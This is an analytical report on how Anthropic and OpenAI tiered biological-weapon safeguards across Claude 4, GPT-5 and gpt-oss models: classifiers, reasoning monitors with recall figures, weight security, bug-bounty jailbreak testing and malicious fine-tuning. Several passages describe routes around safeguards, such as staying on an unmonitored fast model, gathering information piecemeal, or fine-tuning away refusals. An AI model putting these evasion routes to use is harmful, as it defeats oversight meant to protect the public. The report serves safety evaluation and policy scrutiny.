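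The control Anthropic considered most distinctive limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Weights are very large files, so copying them over a slow connection takes a long time, and unusual traffic may reveal the theft. Anthropic has not published its limits, but at 10 megabits per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to leave. In May 2025 the controls were still preliminary. The company hoped eventually to set limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for someone who had already broken into its systems.

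Anthropic had expected that meeting the standard would require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. At launch, 5.2% did, and the company was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

Sonnet 4 needed only ASL-2 security. But employees use the same laptops and offices whichever model they work on, and a company that has built secure storage for one model's weights has little reason to build weaker storage for another's. Anthropic did not say whether it protected Sonnet 4's weights with the same controls as Opus 4's. If it did, Sonnet 4 had better protection against theft than its level required, and putting the two models at different levels saved almost nothing on security.

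### Preparation before the launch

Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 since at least October 2024, when it published non-binding plans for it. The plans already included real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, exemptions for vetted customers, a process for fixing jailbreaks and many of the later security controls. The classifier research followed in January 2025.

The work became more urgent after February, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a warning about its successors. Anthropic then decided to protect its next, most advanced model regardless. On 31 March 2025, it added the CBRN-4 threshold to its policy, specifying the CBRN capability it would have to rule out before releasing a model under ASL-3.

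Anthropic also tested the new classifiers before releasing Opus 4. With HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, it invited researchers from an earlier programme to try to bypass the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reported that this and other testing revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had found fixes for them. After the launch, the bounty moved to Opus 4. Testing on Sonnet 3.7 first let the company find faults without exposing the new model, and it showed that the classifiers could run with a Sonnet model.

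Starting early helped the schedule because Anthropic could refine the protections while it was still developing Opus 4. The company has not said whether the protections delayed the model.

### What customers could use on 22 May

Anthropic released both models on the same day and through the same main channels, except that only Sonnet 4 was available to people who used Claude for free:

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
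|---|---|---|
| Free Claude plan | No | Yes |
| Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Yes | Yes |
| Price per million input tokens | $15 | $3 |
| Price per million output tokens | $75 | $15 |

Developers charge for a model's use by the token, a short piece of text. Opus 4 cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 4. Both models were priced the same as the previous Opus and Sonnet models, so Anthropic did not add a visible charge for the classifiers.

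Sonnet 4 was available without the new filters to a larger potential audience, including people who paid Anthropic nothing. Opus 4's users were all paying customers or people whose employers or software suppliers paid for them. This division made the classifiers cheaper to run overall, but it also made it more important that Anthropic had not underestimated Sonnet 4, since the model with fewer protections was also the easier one to get.

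Anthropic said it applied Opus 4's classifiers and exemption rules consistently across environments, including other companies' clouds, although some technical details of monitoring and rapid response differed. The cloud companies also had to match Anthropic's security controls.

Anthropic wrote little about the lower tier in its ASL-3 report and discussed Sonnet 4's test results only in a footnote. Five days after the launch, Crouse (2025) stated in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that ASL-2 still covered Sonnet 4.

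### The change to the rule on insiders

The most serious criticism of the launch at the time concerned the amended footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). From 14 May, ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

On 23 May, the day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that lowering the bar at the last minute "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work". He pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered. If "systems that process model weights" included most tools for working directly on a model, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff.

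He also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these employees from its standard and still keep out organised criminals, whom the standard still covers. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, and the most useful accounts are those with access to the weights. This is his best argument, because it applies even if every employee is honest. The two-person approval rule partly addresses it, since an intruder with one stolen account would still need someone else's permission. Anthropic had this rule even though its standard no longer required protection against these insiders.

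According to Greenblatt, Anthropic reasoned that theft of the weights was only a small part of the risk from amateurs seeking biological weapons. The other capability that triggers ASL-3 security is the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, and Anthropic also reasoned that the risks from this ability did not depend on theft. Greenblatt replied that thieves might take a valuable model for unrelated reasons and that it could then spread widely.

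In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic gave theft more importance than that explanation suggests, writing that stolen weights would give attackers the persistent, unrestricted access central to its threat model. The two positions are compatible if theft would be very harmful but is very unlikely, as Anthropic believed. But it believed theft was unlikely partly because of its security controls, so that belief is a weak reason for relaxing the requirements for them.

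Greenblatt also raised the possibility that Anthropic had been in breach of its policy before the change. The policy requires ASL-3 protections once the company cannot rule out that a model needs them. He asked why Anthropic would change the old wording if its controls had already met it, but acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too costly to keep. The timing justifies suspicion but does not establish a breach. The ASL-3 report does not give the date Anthropic reached its conclusion about Opus 4, so outsiders cannot compare that date with 14 May.

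For biological weapons, the change probably affected trust in the policy more than the immediate danger. Outsiders have less reason to rely on a policy when the developer loosens a standard just before having to meet it. Greenblatt thought the weaker security standard was defensible at the CBRN-3 threshold, but much less so for models that could speed up AI research. He also considered other developers' security commitments worse.

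The wording later caused another dispute. The online essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" ordinarily means people who work at Anthropic, so the exclusion should not extend to staff at Amazon or Google, which host Claude. On that reading, ASL-3 security has to withstand theft by those staff, who far outnumber Anthropic's own and whom Anthropic does not manage. The footnote does not settle the question, because it defines insiders by their access and not by their employer.

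### Whether Anthropic ever settled Opus 4's status

In May 2025 Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and its public documents contain no sign that it later confirmed or withdrew the designation. The *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August with Claude Opus 4.1, still described both Opus models' ASL-3 status as precautionary. The public history of Anthropic's policy, which runs to May 2026, does not mention a decision on Opus 4. Anthropic kept using the levels, and a later risk report still listed separate protections for ASL-2 and ASL-3 models.

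Under the policy, Anthropic had little reason to determine whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, since confirming that it did would not have changed the safeguards. Showing that it did not would have saved the cost of the classifiers, but Anthropic would have needed stronger evidence of safety than it had at launch, and it was about to replace the model.

A precautionary safeguard level can carry over to later models, as it did with Opus 4.1. Under the policy, Anthropic has to repeat its full assessment only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests and kept the new model at ASL-3, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed that level.

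## GPT-5: stricter safeguards for the reasoning models, not the fast model

Anthropic's customers chose between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 by name. From August 2025, ChatGPT users saw a single product called GPT-5, and a router usually chose which model answered them. OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards to the reasoning models in that product but not to the fast model, so a user could move from one safeguard level to the other without knowing.

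### Six names and a router

OpenAI presented each member of the family as the successor to an earlier model. The fast model, gpt-5-main, replaced GPT-4o, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, replaced o3. Like o3, gpt-5-thinking works through a problem in a long internal "chain of thought" before it answers. The fast and reasoning models each have a smaller "mini" version, and developers could also use a still smaller reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano. The sixth name, gpt-5-thinking-pro, refers to gpt-5-thinking when it uses extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. Other companies could build some of the models into their own software through OpenAI's API.

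| Model | Predecessor | Where people used it | Named as High in biology | Biological monitors on its traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | ChatGPT | No | None mentioned |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT, after a usage limit | No | None mentioned |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | ChatGPT and the API | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | ChatGPT, after a usage limit, and the API | No | Yes |
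| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | The API | No | None mentioned |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | ChatGPT | Yes, as a setting of gpt-5-thinking | Yes |

The router chooses a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools the answer will need and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps retraining it on user behavior, including when people switch models manually and which answers they prefer. The share of questions that reaches each model can therefore change after launch even if OpenAI releases nothing new. When someone reaches a usage limit, the mini version of each model takes over.

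ChatGPT's default was a routed system rather than gpt-5-main alone. Although gpt-5-main answered most questions, the system could send a user's next message to a model with stricter protections. Anthropic separated its models more cleanly, because people on the free Claude plan could not use Opus 4 at all.

### Which models got the stricter protections

Most of the system card suggests that the High designation covers only gpt-5-thinking, although OpenAI's phrase "this launch" could imply a broader scope. In the chapter on safeguards, OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the release of gpt-5-thinking as High, and it names the models that each measure covers. OpenAI concluded that the whole "gpt-5 model series" fell short of the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it published no such conclusion about the series for biology.

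OpenAI's monitors checked all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, including the pro setting, and to gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though the company had not designated the mini model as High. OpenAI gave no reason for including it. One likely reason is that the mini model takes over when someone reaches the limit on gpt-5-thinking. Without monitors on it, the heaviest users of gpt-5-thinking would have lost the protections once they reached that limit.

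OpenAI's list of monitored traffic omits the fast models, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-main-mini, but it also omits one reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano.

OpenAI discusses no biological results for gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking-nano in the card and doesn't explain the omission. An appendix covers the two mini models and the nano model, but only with standard tests of whether they produce forbidden content, resist known jailbreaks and respond safely to images. Good results on these tests don't show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

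OpenAI therefore published no evidence to support the lower tier. It may have tested these models privately, since its framework requires it to assess every frontier model it plans to release, and it keeps a fuller version of its safeguards report internal. People who doubted Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 could argue about ten published tests, but OpenAI released nothing comparable for gpt-5-main.

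Scores in other fields give a rough idea of the gap. On a set of difficult health questions, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2%, gpt-5-thinking-mini 40.3% and gpt-5-main 25.5%, which is consistent with OpenAI's decision to apply stricter safeguards only to the reasoning models. On short factual questions without web access, however, gpt-5-main answered 46% correctly, compared with 55% for gpt-5-thinking and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scored lower partly because it declined to guess. The fast model seems to have been nearly as good as gpt-5-thinking at recalling facts but much worse at hard problems.

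A novice trying to make a weapon would need both facts and help solving problems. OpenAI's biological tests lean towards finding faults in laboratory work, where reasoning presumably matters more. That would be a reasonable argument for exempting gpt-5-main, but OpenAI did not make it. A model's rank in the family is also an unreliable guide to any one ability. In simulated attacks on computer networks, for example, gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking.

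### Biological results close to those of o3

SecureBio, which also supplied tests for the Claude 4 models, compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 and ran each test ten times. OpenAI published the averages:

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | Not given |
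| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

The new model scored higher on two tests and lower on three. The 0.6-point difference on the full Virology Capabilities Test was smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. Both models scored far higher than the experts, who answered questions chosen to match their specialties.

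SecureBio also gave longer tasks to helpful-only versions of gpt-5-thinking and o3. They scored almost the same on designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes (0.825 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.830 for o3). gpt-5-thinking was slightly worse at programming a laboratory robot (0.15 against 0.22) and slightly better at a DNA design task that also involved evading the screening of orders (0.579 against 0.493). The ordinary version of gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in these tests.

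The helpful-only version scored lower than the ordinary one on the Virology Capabilities Test (37.7% against 41.4%) and on the Human Pathogen test (42.9% against 53.7%), even though a helpful-only version should show a model's full ability. SecureBio tested versions dated about two weeks apart, which may account for some of the difference. The extra training to remove refusals may also have made the model a little worse at biology. In that case, the results from the longer tasks would understate what the ordinary model could do if someone got past its refusals.

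OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. One had 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures that specialists had written from their own work. gpt-5-thinking scored highest, but only one percentage point above o3. On multiple-choice questions about unwritten know-how, o3 was still ahead. No model reached the experts' combined score of 80% on those questions, but all passed 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of individual experts. On another set, about mistakes in published protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.

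Other results were less reassuring. All the models beat the experts on virology troubleshooting with images, and a helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking seemed able to combine information on all five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI did not explain how it weighed the high scores against the low ones.

OpenAI did not treat o3 as High when it released the model in April 2025. This follows from the GPT-5 system card, which calls ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, the company's first release at that level. o3 and gpt-5-thinking therefore got different levels about four months apart, despite nearly the same biological test results. Either o3 probably deserved the same protections in April, or gpt-5-thinking's test results didn't justify them in August.

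OpenAI's main reason for the stricter designation was to be ready for later updates, which does not depend on gpt-5-thinking being better than o3. By August, the company also had much of what it needed. It reused the monitoring models it had built for ChatGPT agent, so the stricter level took less preparation than it would have in the spring. The designation reflects OpenAI's plans and readiness more than a jump in danger between o3 and GPT-5.

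OpenAI took precautions with the reasoning models because it expected the next advances there, although they had not been proven to have dangerous ability. For the time being, it did not extend those precautions to the fast models, including gpt-5-main.

### From the question to the answer

Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected that a person trying to make a weapon would have to keep asking for help over weeks or months. It prepared for novices, who are the subject of the High threshold, and also for experts seeking help with known threats. To decide what to block, it divided biological content into three classes:

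| Class | What it covers | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Help with no likely legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use | Help that makes a real difference to designing, altering, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, including for vaccines | Give no detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and concepts | Answer |

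The first protection is the model's training. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini to follow these rules, and it trained all the GPT-5 models with a method it calls safe completions. Earlier models learned mostly to comply or refuse based on what the user appeared to want. With safe completions, a model learns to judge whether its own answer would be safe, so it can explain a sensitive subject in general terms and leave out the working detail. On difficult prompts written by biologists, gpt-5-thinking gave an acceptable answer 92.1% of the time without other safeguards, compared with 93.6% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 82.9% for o3.

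Two automated checks then cover the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answer. A fast topic classifier first determines whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, decides which class the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. Running the slower model only on biology content saves computing power, as in the two-stage classifiers that Anthropic described in 2026.

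| Check | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier: is this about biology? | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor: is this dangerous? (hard cases only) | 0.838 | 0.647 |

In OpenAI's test, the topic classifier had a recall of 96%, meaning it caught 96 of every 100 biology conversations. Its precision was about 74%, meaning about 26 of every 100 conversations it flagged were about something else. These false flags matter little to users, because the classifier only passes the conversations to the monitor. Missed biology conversations are more serious because they never reach the monitor.

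The monitor caught about 84 of every 100 dangerous examples, and about 35 of every 100 flags were wrong. OpenAI chose hard examples, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk research, so the monitor should catch a larger share of ordinary dangerous requests. The share of wrong flags in ordinary use is harder to predict, because real traffic contains fewer borderline questions but also far fewer dangerous ones. OpenAI accepted that the checks would sometimes block safe uses in order to catch more of the harmful ones. It measured these figures for ChatGPT agent and did not repeat the tests for GPT-5.

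OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, to look for people trying to use the covered models to create a weapon. It can ban them, try to stop them from returning under another account and, in extreme cases, inform the police.

Nineteen outside testers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours on the API version and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these produced information practically useful for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. OpenAI also gave non-public details of the safeguards to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was fixing it when it published the system card, and said that anyone developing such a jailbreak in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban.

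When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI was still building a trusted-access programme for scientists with a legitimate need. The programme would give approved customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions, but no help with weaponisation. Until it was ready, a vaccine researcher had to accept the restrictions or use another model. Anthropic already had a process for exempting known customers when it released Opus 4.

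OpenAI described its controls on access, outgoing data and insiders as protections for the weights of "the GPT-5 models", without limiting them to gpt-5-thinking. Here too, applying stricter safeguards only to the reasoning models saved the developer little, if anything, on protection against theft.

### What users and developers encountered

The monitors applied to a model's traffic regardless of the user's plan. Free and paid users both received answers from gpt-5-main, which OpenAI tested on the two groups before publishing the system card. Both groups had the same monitors when gpt-5-thinking answered their questions, and only the fast model's protections when gpt-5-main did.

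A single conversation could be monitored at some points and not at others. Someone might begin with a simple question, which the router would probably send to gpt-5-main, and then ask a harder one that went to gpt-5-thinking, at which point the monitors would start reading the user's messages and the model's answers. Monitoring could stop again if the router switched back to gpt-5-main. OpenAI did not say in the card whether, after a switch, the monitor also considered earlier answers from gpt-5-main. This matters because OpenAI recognised the risk that people might collect dangerous information in small pieces that each look harmless.

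The router therefore affected safety. If it sent every difficult biology question to gpt-5-thinking, the strongest help would always come with the strictest checks. But the training signals OpenAI listed for the router measure which model people choose, which answers they like and whether the answers are correct, not biological risk.

Someone trying to avoid the monitors would have had to settle for gpt-5-main, the weaker, fast model. OpenAI published nothing on what that model could do in biology, so it is unclear whether this was a sufficient obstacle. In a general test with known jailbreaks, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of prompts about non-violent crime, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. The test was not about biology, but it suggests that the model with fewer outside checks was also easier to manipulate.

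API customers choose a model directly. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the router for the next version, GPT-5.1, was not available through the API. With GPT-5, OpenAI gave API customers direct access to gpt-5-thinking, the mini version and the nano version, and applied the stricter safeguards to the first two. A company building on OpenAI's main API product was therefore subject to those safeguards from the start, although most ChatGPT questions went to a fast model outside them.

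The release was also the first time OpenAI had offered a model it treated as High through the API. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can see which account asked a question, but in the API it sees only the developer's account, which may serve thousands of people. OpenAI introduced a field called safety_identifier that lets developers label each end user separately. If one person asks for dangerous information, OpenAI can then block that person without cutting off the developer's other users.

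The field was optional at first. OpenAI said it would recommend it to developers whose traffic repeatedly contained harmful biological requests, and might withdraw access from any who declined. For a flagged user, OpenAI could hold back an answer until the monitor had checked it, or interrupt one partway through. It could also require identity or payment details before letting a developer use the two covered models. It also screened the outputs of customers whose contracts said OpenAI would keep no record of them.

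Applying different safeguards to sibling models therefore helped OpenAI's API customers less than it helped Anthropic's. A developer who wanted to avoid the Claude classifiers could use Sonnet 4, a strong model at a fifth of the price of Opus 4. Of the three GPT-5 models that OpenAI's system card listed for the API, only the smallest was outside the stricter safeguards.

### How OpenAI classified its later fast models

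OpenAI soon began calling its fast models "Instant," including earlier versions of GPT-5's fast model. For the next nine months, it made inconsistent statements about these models' biological level.

| Date | Fast model | OpenAI's statement on biology |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | gpt-5-main | Names gpt-5-thinking as High, but also "this launch" |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Treats "GPT-5.1" as High |
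| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Names gpt-5.2-thinking as High, but also "this launch" |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Gives no level |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High, the first Instant model at that level |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | High, along with its two larger siblings |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, updated | High, along with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol |

In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High, "as we did for GPT-5 at launch". Taken literally, that includes the fast models of both generations. The distinction between fast and reasoning models was also becoming less clear in practice, since GPT-5.1 Instant could determine whether to reason before answering.

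A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used narrower wording. It listed gpt-5.2-thinking as High, like its predecessors gpt-5.1-thinking and gpt-5-thinking. It again used the phrase "this launch" and said that "these models" remained on the cusp of the threshold, without specifying which models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no chapter on the Preparedness Framework. The company wrote only that its approach to safety was largely the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant. In a table of safety results, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3 Instant and its two predecessors perfect scores of 1.00 for biology. But the test measures how often a model avoids unsafe answers, so it can't show what the models could do if they didn't refuse.

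In its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant its first Instant model to be treated as High in biology and chemistry. It follows that OpenAI had not treated earlier Instant models, including GPT-5's fast model, as High, and that its statement about "GPT-5.1" was loosely worded. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's silence about gpt-5-main in August 2025 reflected a real difference in level.

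GPT-5.5 Instant's biological results were modest. OpenAI reported that the model beat the experts on virology questions with images, as did every model in the comparison. It fell short of the experts' combined score on errors in published protocols. On unpublished procedures, it did worse than the other models and fell below OpenAI's indicative threshold. On unwritten know-how, it passed the expert score only if OpenAI counted its refusals as correct.

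For cybersecurity, OpenAI explained that GPT-5.5 Instant closely matched an earlier reasoning model already at the High level. It based this on tests at very high reasoning effort, although ChatGPT users would get the model at low effort. OpenAI gave no comparable explanation for biology. If it applied the same reasoning there, it was judging the fast model by what it could do with more time to think. By that standard, gpt-5-main's normal speed would have been a poor reason to exempt it in 2025.

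GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than before on some artificial tests of whether it would answer dangerous biology questions. When OpenAI tested the model together with its automated monitors, the combination did much better. The change therefore had a practical effect, because the monitors made up for at least part of the lost reliability in the model's own training.

By the summer OpenAI was no longer dividing its models mainly by speed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest to run. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, compared these sizes to Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology but adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities, so siblings could have different protections at the same level.

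In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of Sol and Luna, again treating both as High. Plus and Pro subscribers could use a slider to set how much effort Sol put into an answer. Once one model could answer quickly or slowly, it made little sense to give fast answers a lower safeguard level.

GPT-6 followed the same pattern of sizes. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* reports that the first GPT-6 models reached paying users about a month before OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In those conversations, paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol and free users got the lighter GPT-6 Luna. Subscribers got access on 7 October 2026 and free users a day later, according to *GPT‑6 pour tous* (Loupia, 2026). OpenAI had treated both sizes as High in the previous generation, so Luna is probably High in GPT-6 too.

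OpenAI kept its fast models below the High level for about nine months, from August 2025 to May 2026. It then extended the stricter safeguards to some of its most heavily used models, which suggests that it could afford to monitor them by then. It is uncertain whether it could have afforded this in August 2025, because OpenAI has not published what its monitors cost to run.

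## gpt-oss: open weights released two days before GPT-5

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could download the models, modify them and run them on their own hardware. OpenAI can change the safeguards on GPT-5 at any time because it runs those models itself, but it has no such control over copies of gpt-oss that others have downloaded. The gpt-oss models are not part of the GPT-5 family, but they came out in the same week as gpt-5-thinking and without the High designation that OpenAI gave that model.

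OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing, or to be more harmful, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. thezvi, who quoted this acknowledgment in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought the company had "caved under various pressures" in releasing open weights at all.

| | Hosted model, such as gpt-5-main | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see what people ask it | OpenAI | Whoever runs the copy |
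| Getting past its refusals | Users need a jailbreak | Anyone with the skills can train the refusals away |
| Fixing a weakness | OpenAI can change the model or add monitors | OpenAI can publish a new version, but old copies remain |
| Stopping a dangerous user | OpenAI can close the account | OpenAI has no account to close |
| Raising the safeguard level later | Possible | Impossible for copies people already have |

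A company that offers gpt-oss to its customers can add filters, but someone running a private copy doesn't have to. The only protections that come with every copy are those trained into the weights. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the training data and trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. If an attacker can overcome both measures, the release is safe only to the extent that the models aren't capable enough to help the attacker much.

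### Two delays before the release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 31 March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year. According to ActuIA, it would be OpenAI's first open-weight model since GPT-2 in 2019. The company planned to release it in June but postponed it. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports that Altman attributed this first delay to something "unexpected and quite amazing" that the research team had done, not to safety.

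On Friday 11 July, Altman announced a second delay, writing that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed time for "additional safety tests" and to "review high-risk areas". He gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him explaining that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, making the same point: "This one can't be deprecated".

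The models came out 25 days after Altman's post, two and a half to just over three weeks later than planned. Altman did not say which tests were outstanding. OpenAI had asked outside reviewers of its safety study to suggest only changes it could make within 14 working days, or nearly three weeks. The delay may have given it time to make those changes, though the similar timing could be a coincidence.

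### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that this tests the wrong version, because a determined attacker will modify the model first. The team, all from OpenAI, therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity, using a method it called malicious fine-tuning.

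The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training tools, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best training methods. Such an attacker has far greater means than the novice in the definition of High capability, but is a sensible one to test against for open weights, because one skilled group could modify the model and share it with many novices.

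The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and with a little adjustment the model kept its general abilities. The team then gave it additional training in biology and in using a web browser for research, a step developers don't normally take with helpful-only models.

For comparison, the team used a helpful-only version of o3 and three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The team judged that o3 was below the High threshold, so a score below o3's would suggest that gpt-oss was also below the threshold.

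### Strong on knowledge, weak on laboratory faults

OpenAI used much the same biological tests as it did for gpt-5-thinking. Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, report expert scores for most of them, and Wallace and colleagues give the one for the long-form questions:

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
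| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Unwritten know-how | 63% (threshold for the top fifth of experts); 80% (experts' combined answers) | Between the two |
| Errors in published protocols | 42% (median); 54% (a higher expert baseline) | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (threshold for the top fifth of experts) | Below |

The released version scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused them all, so testing only that version would have missed much of what the model could do after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did better than the experts and about as well as the other open models. It was weaker at diagnosing failed laboratory procedures, even after extra training in that skill.

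It scored one point higher than o3 on unwritten know-how and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It had no such lead in the results Agarwal and colleagues published. The two documents use slightly different versions of the model, so their figures are not exactly comparable.

SecureBio also tested the model. On four sets of questions, the fine-tuned versions averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand, and concluded that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and went into less depth.

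OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology, even after this training. OpenAI did not repeat the exercise on gpt-oss-20b, which was reasonable because the smaller model was generally weaker. For example, it scored 42.5% on a set of health questions, against 57.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Assuming that a smaller model is below High is safer when its larger sibling is also below High than when the developer treats the larger sibling as High, as with GPT-5.

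The study also cast doubt on the filtering of the training data. OpenAI had reused its filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved the amount of some biological material. The researchers expected o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, to do better in biology. With its refusals removed in the same way, it did about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because attackers might gain little by restoring the missing material. But the result also means the reduction probably gave little protection, and the study had already shown that the refusals could be removed.

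### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI's second argument for the release did not depend on the High threshold. If equally capable open models already existed, an attacker would gain little from one more. On most of the tests, at least one competitor matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. However, the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was usually the best of the open models, and it was clearly better at finding errors in unpublished procedures.

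The comparison probably overstated OpenAI's contribution to the risk. The researchers did not fine-tune the competing models and mostly tested them without a browser, so the scores probably understated those models' worst-case abilities.

The result also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio found was generally weaker than the fine-tuned model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing, and largely because of their scores, OpenAI could say it was not significantly advancing the state of the art. A developer that uses this argument can release a more dangerous model whenever its competitors do. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and warned that a series of small steps could bring open models to High capability without any one release standing out.

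### What the outside reviewers changed

Before finishing the study, OpenAI showed a draft to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These reviewers also saw details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and had an hour to question the study's researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

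Several of these changes made the test more convincing. OpenAI trained the model on more material about faulty protocols, replaced an outdated virology test, and added the questions about unpublished procedures, whose answers a model could not find online. It also separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts at each test and choose the best, which OpenAI thought would add little. Another was to stop using the test on published protocols to set its thresholds, because that test imperfectly covers real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept the test, saying it measured something the others did not.

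Finally, the reviewers wanted OpenAI to estimate how capable open and hosted models would be when used together. Someone could put most questions to a stronger hosted model and turn to an open one only when the hosted model refused. OpenAI replied that hosted models already answered nearly all the test questions, which are mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the test would reveal little about malicious tasks. That is a fair objection to the proposed test, but it leaves the risk unmeasured. An open model could weaken the protection on a hosted one even if it is less capable overall.

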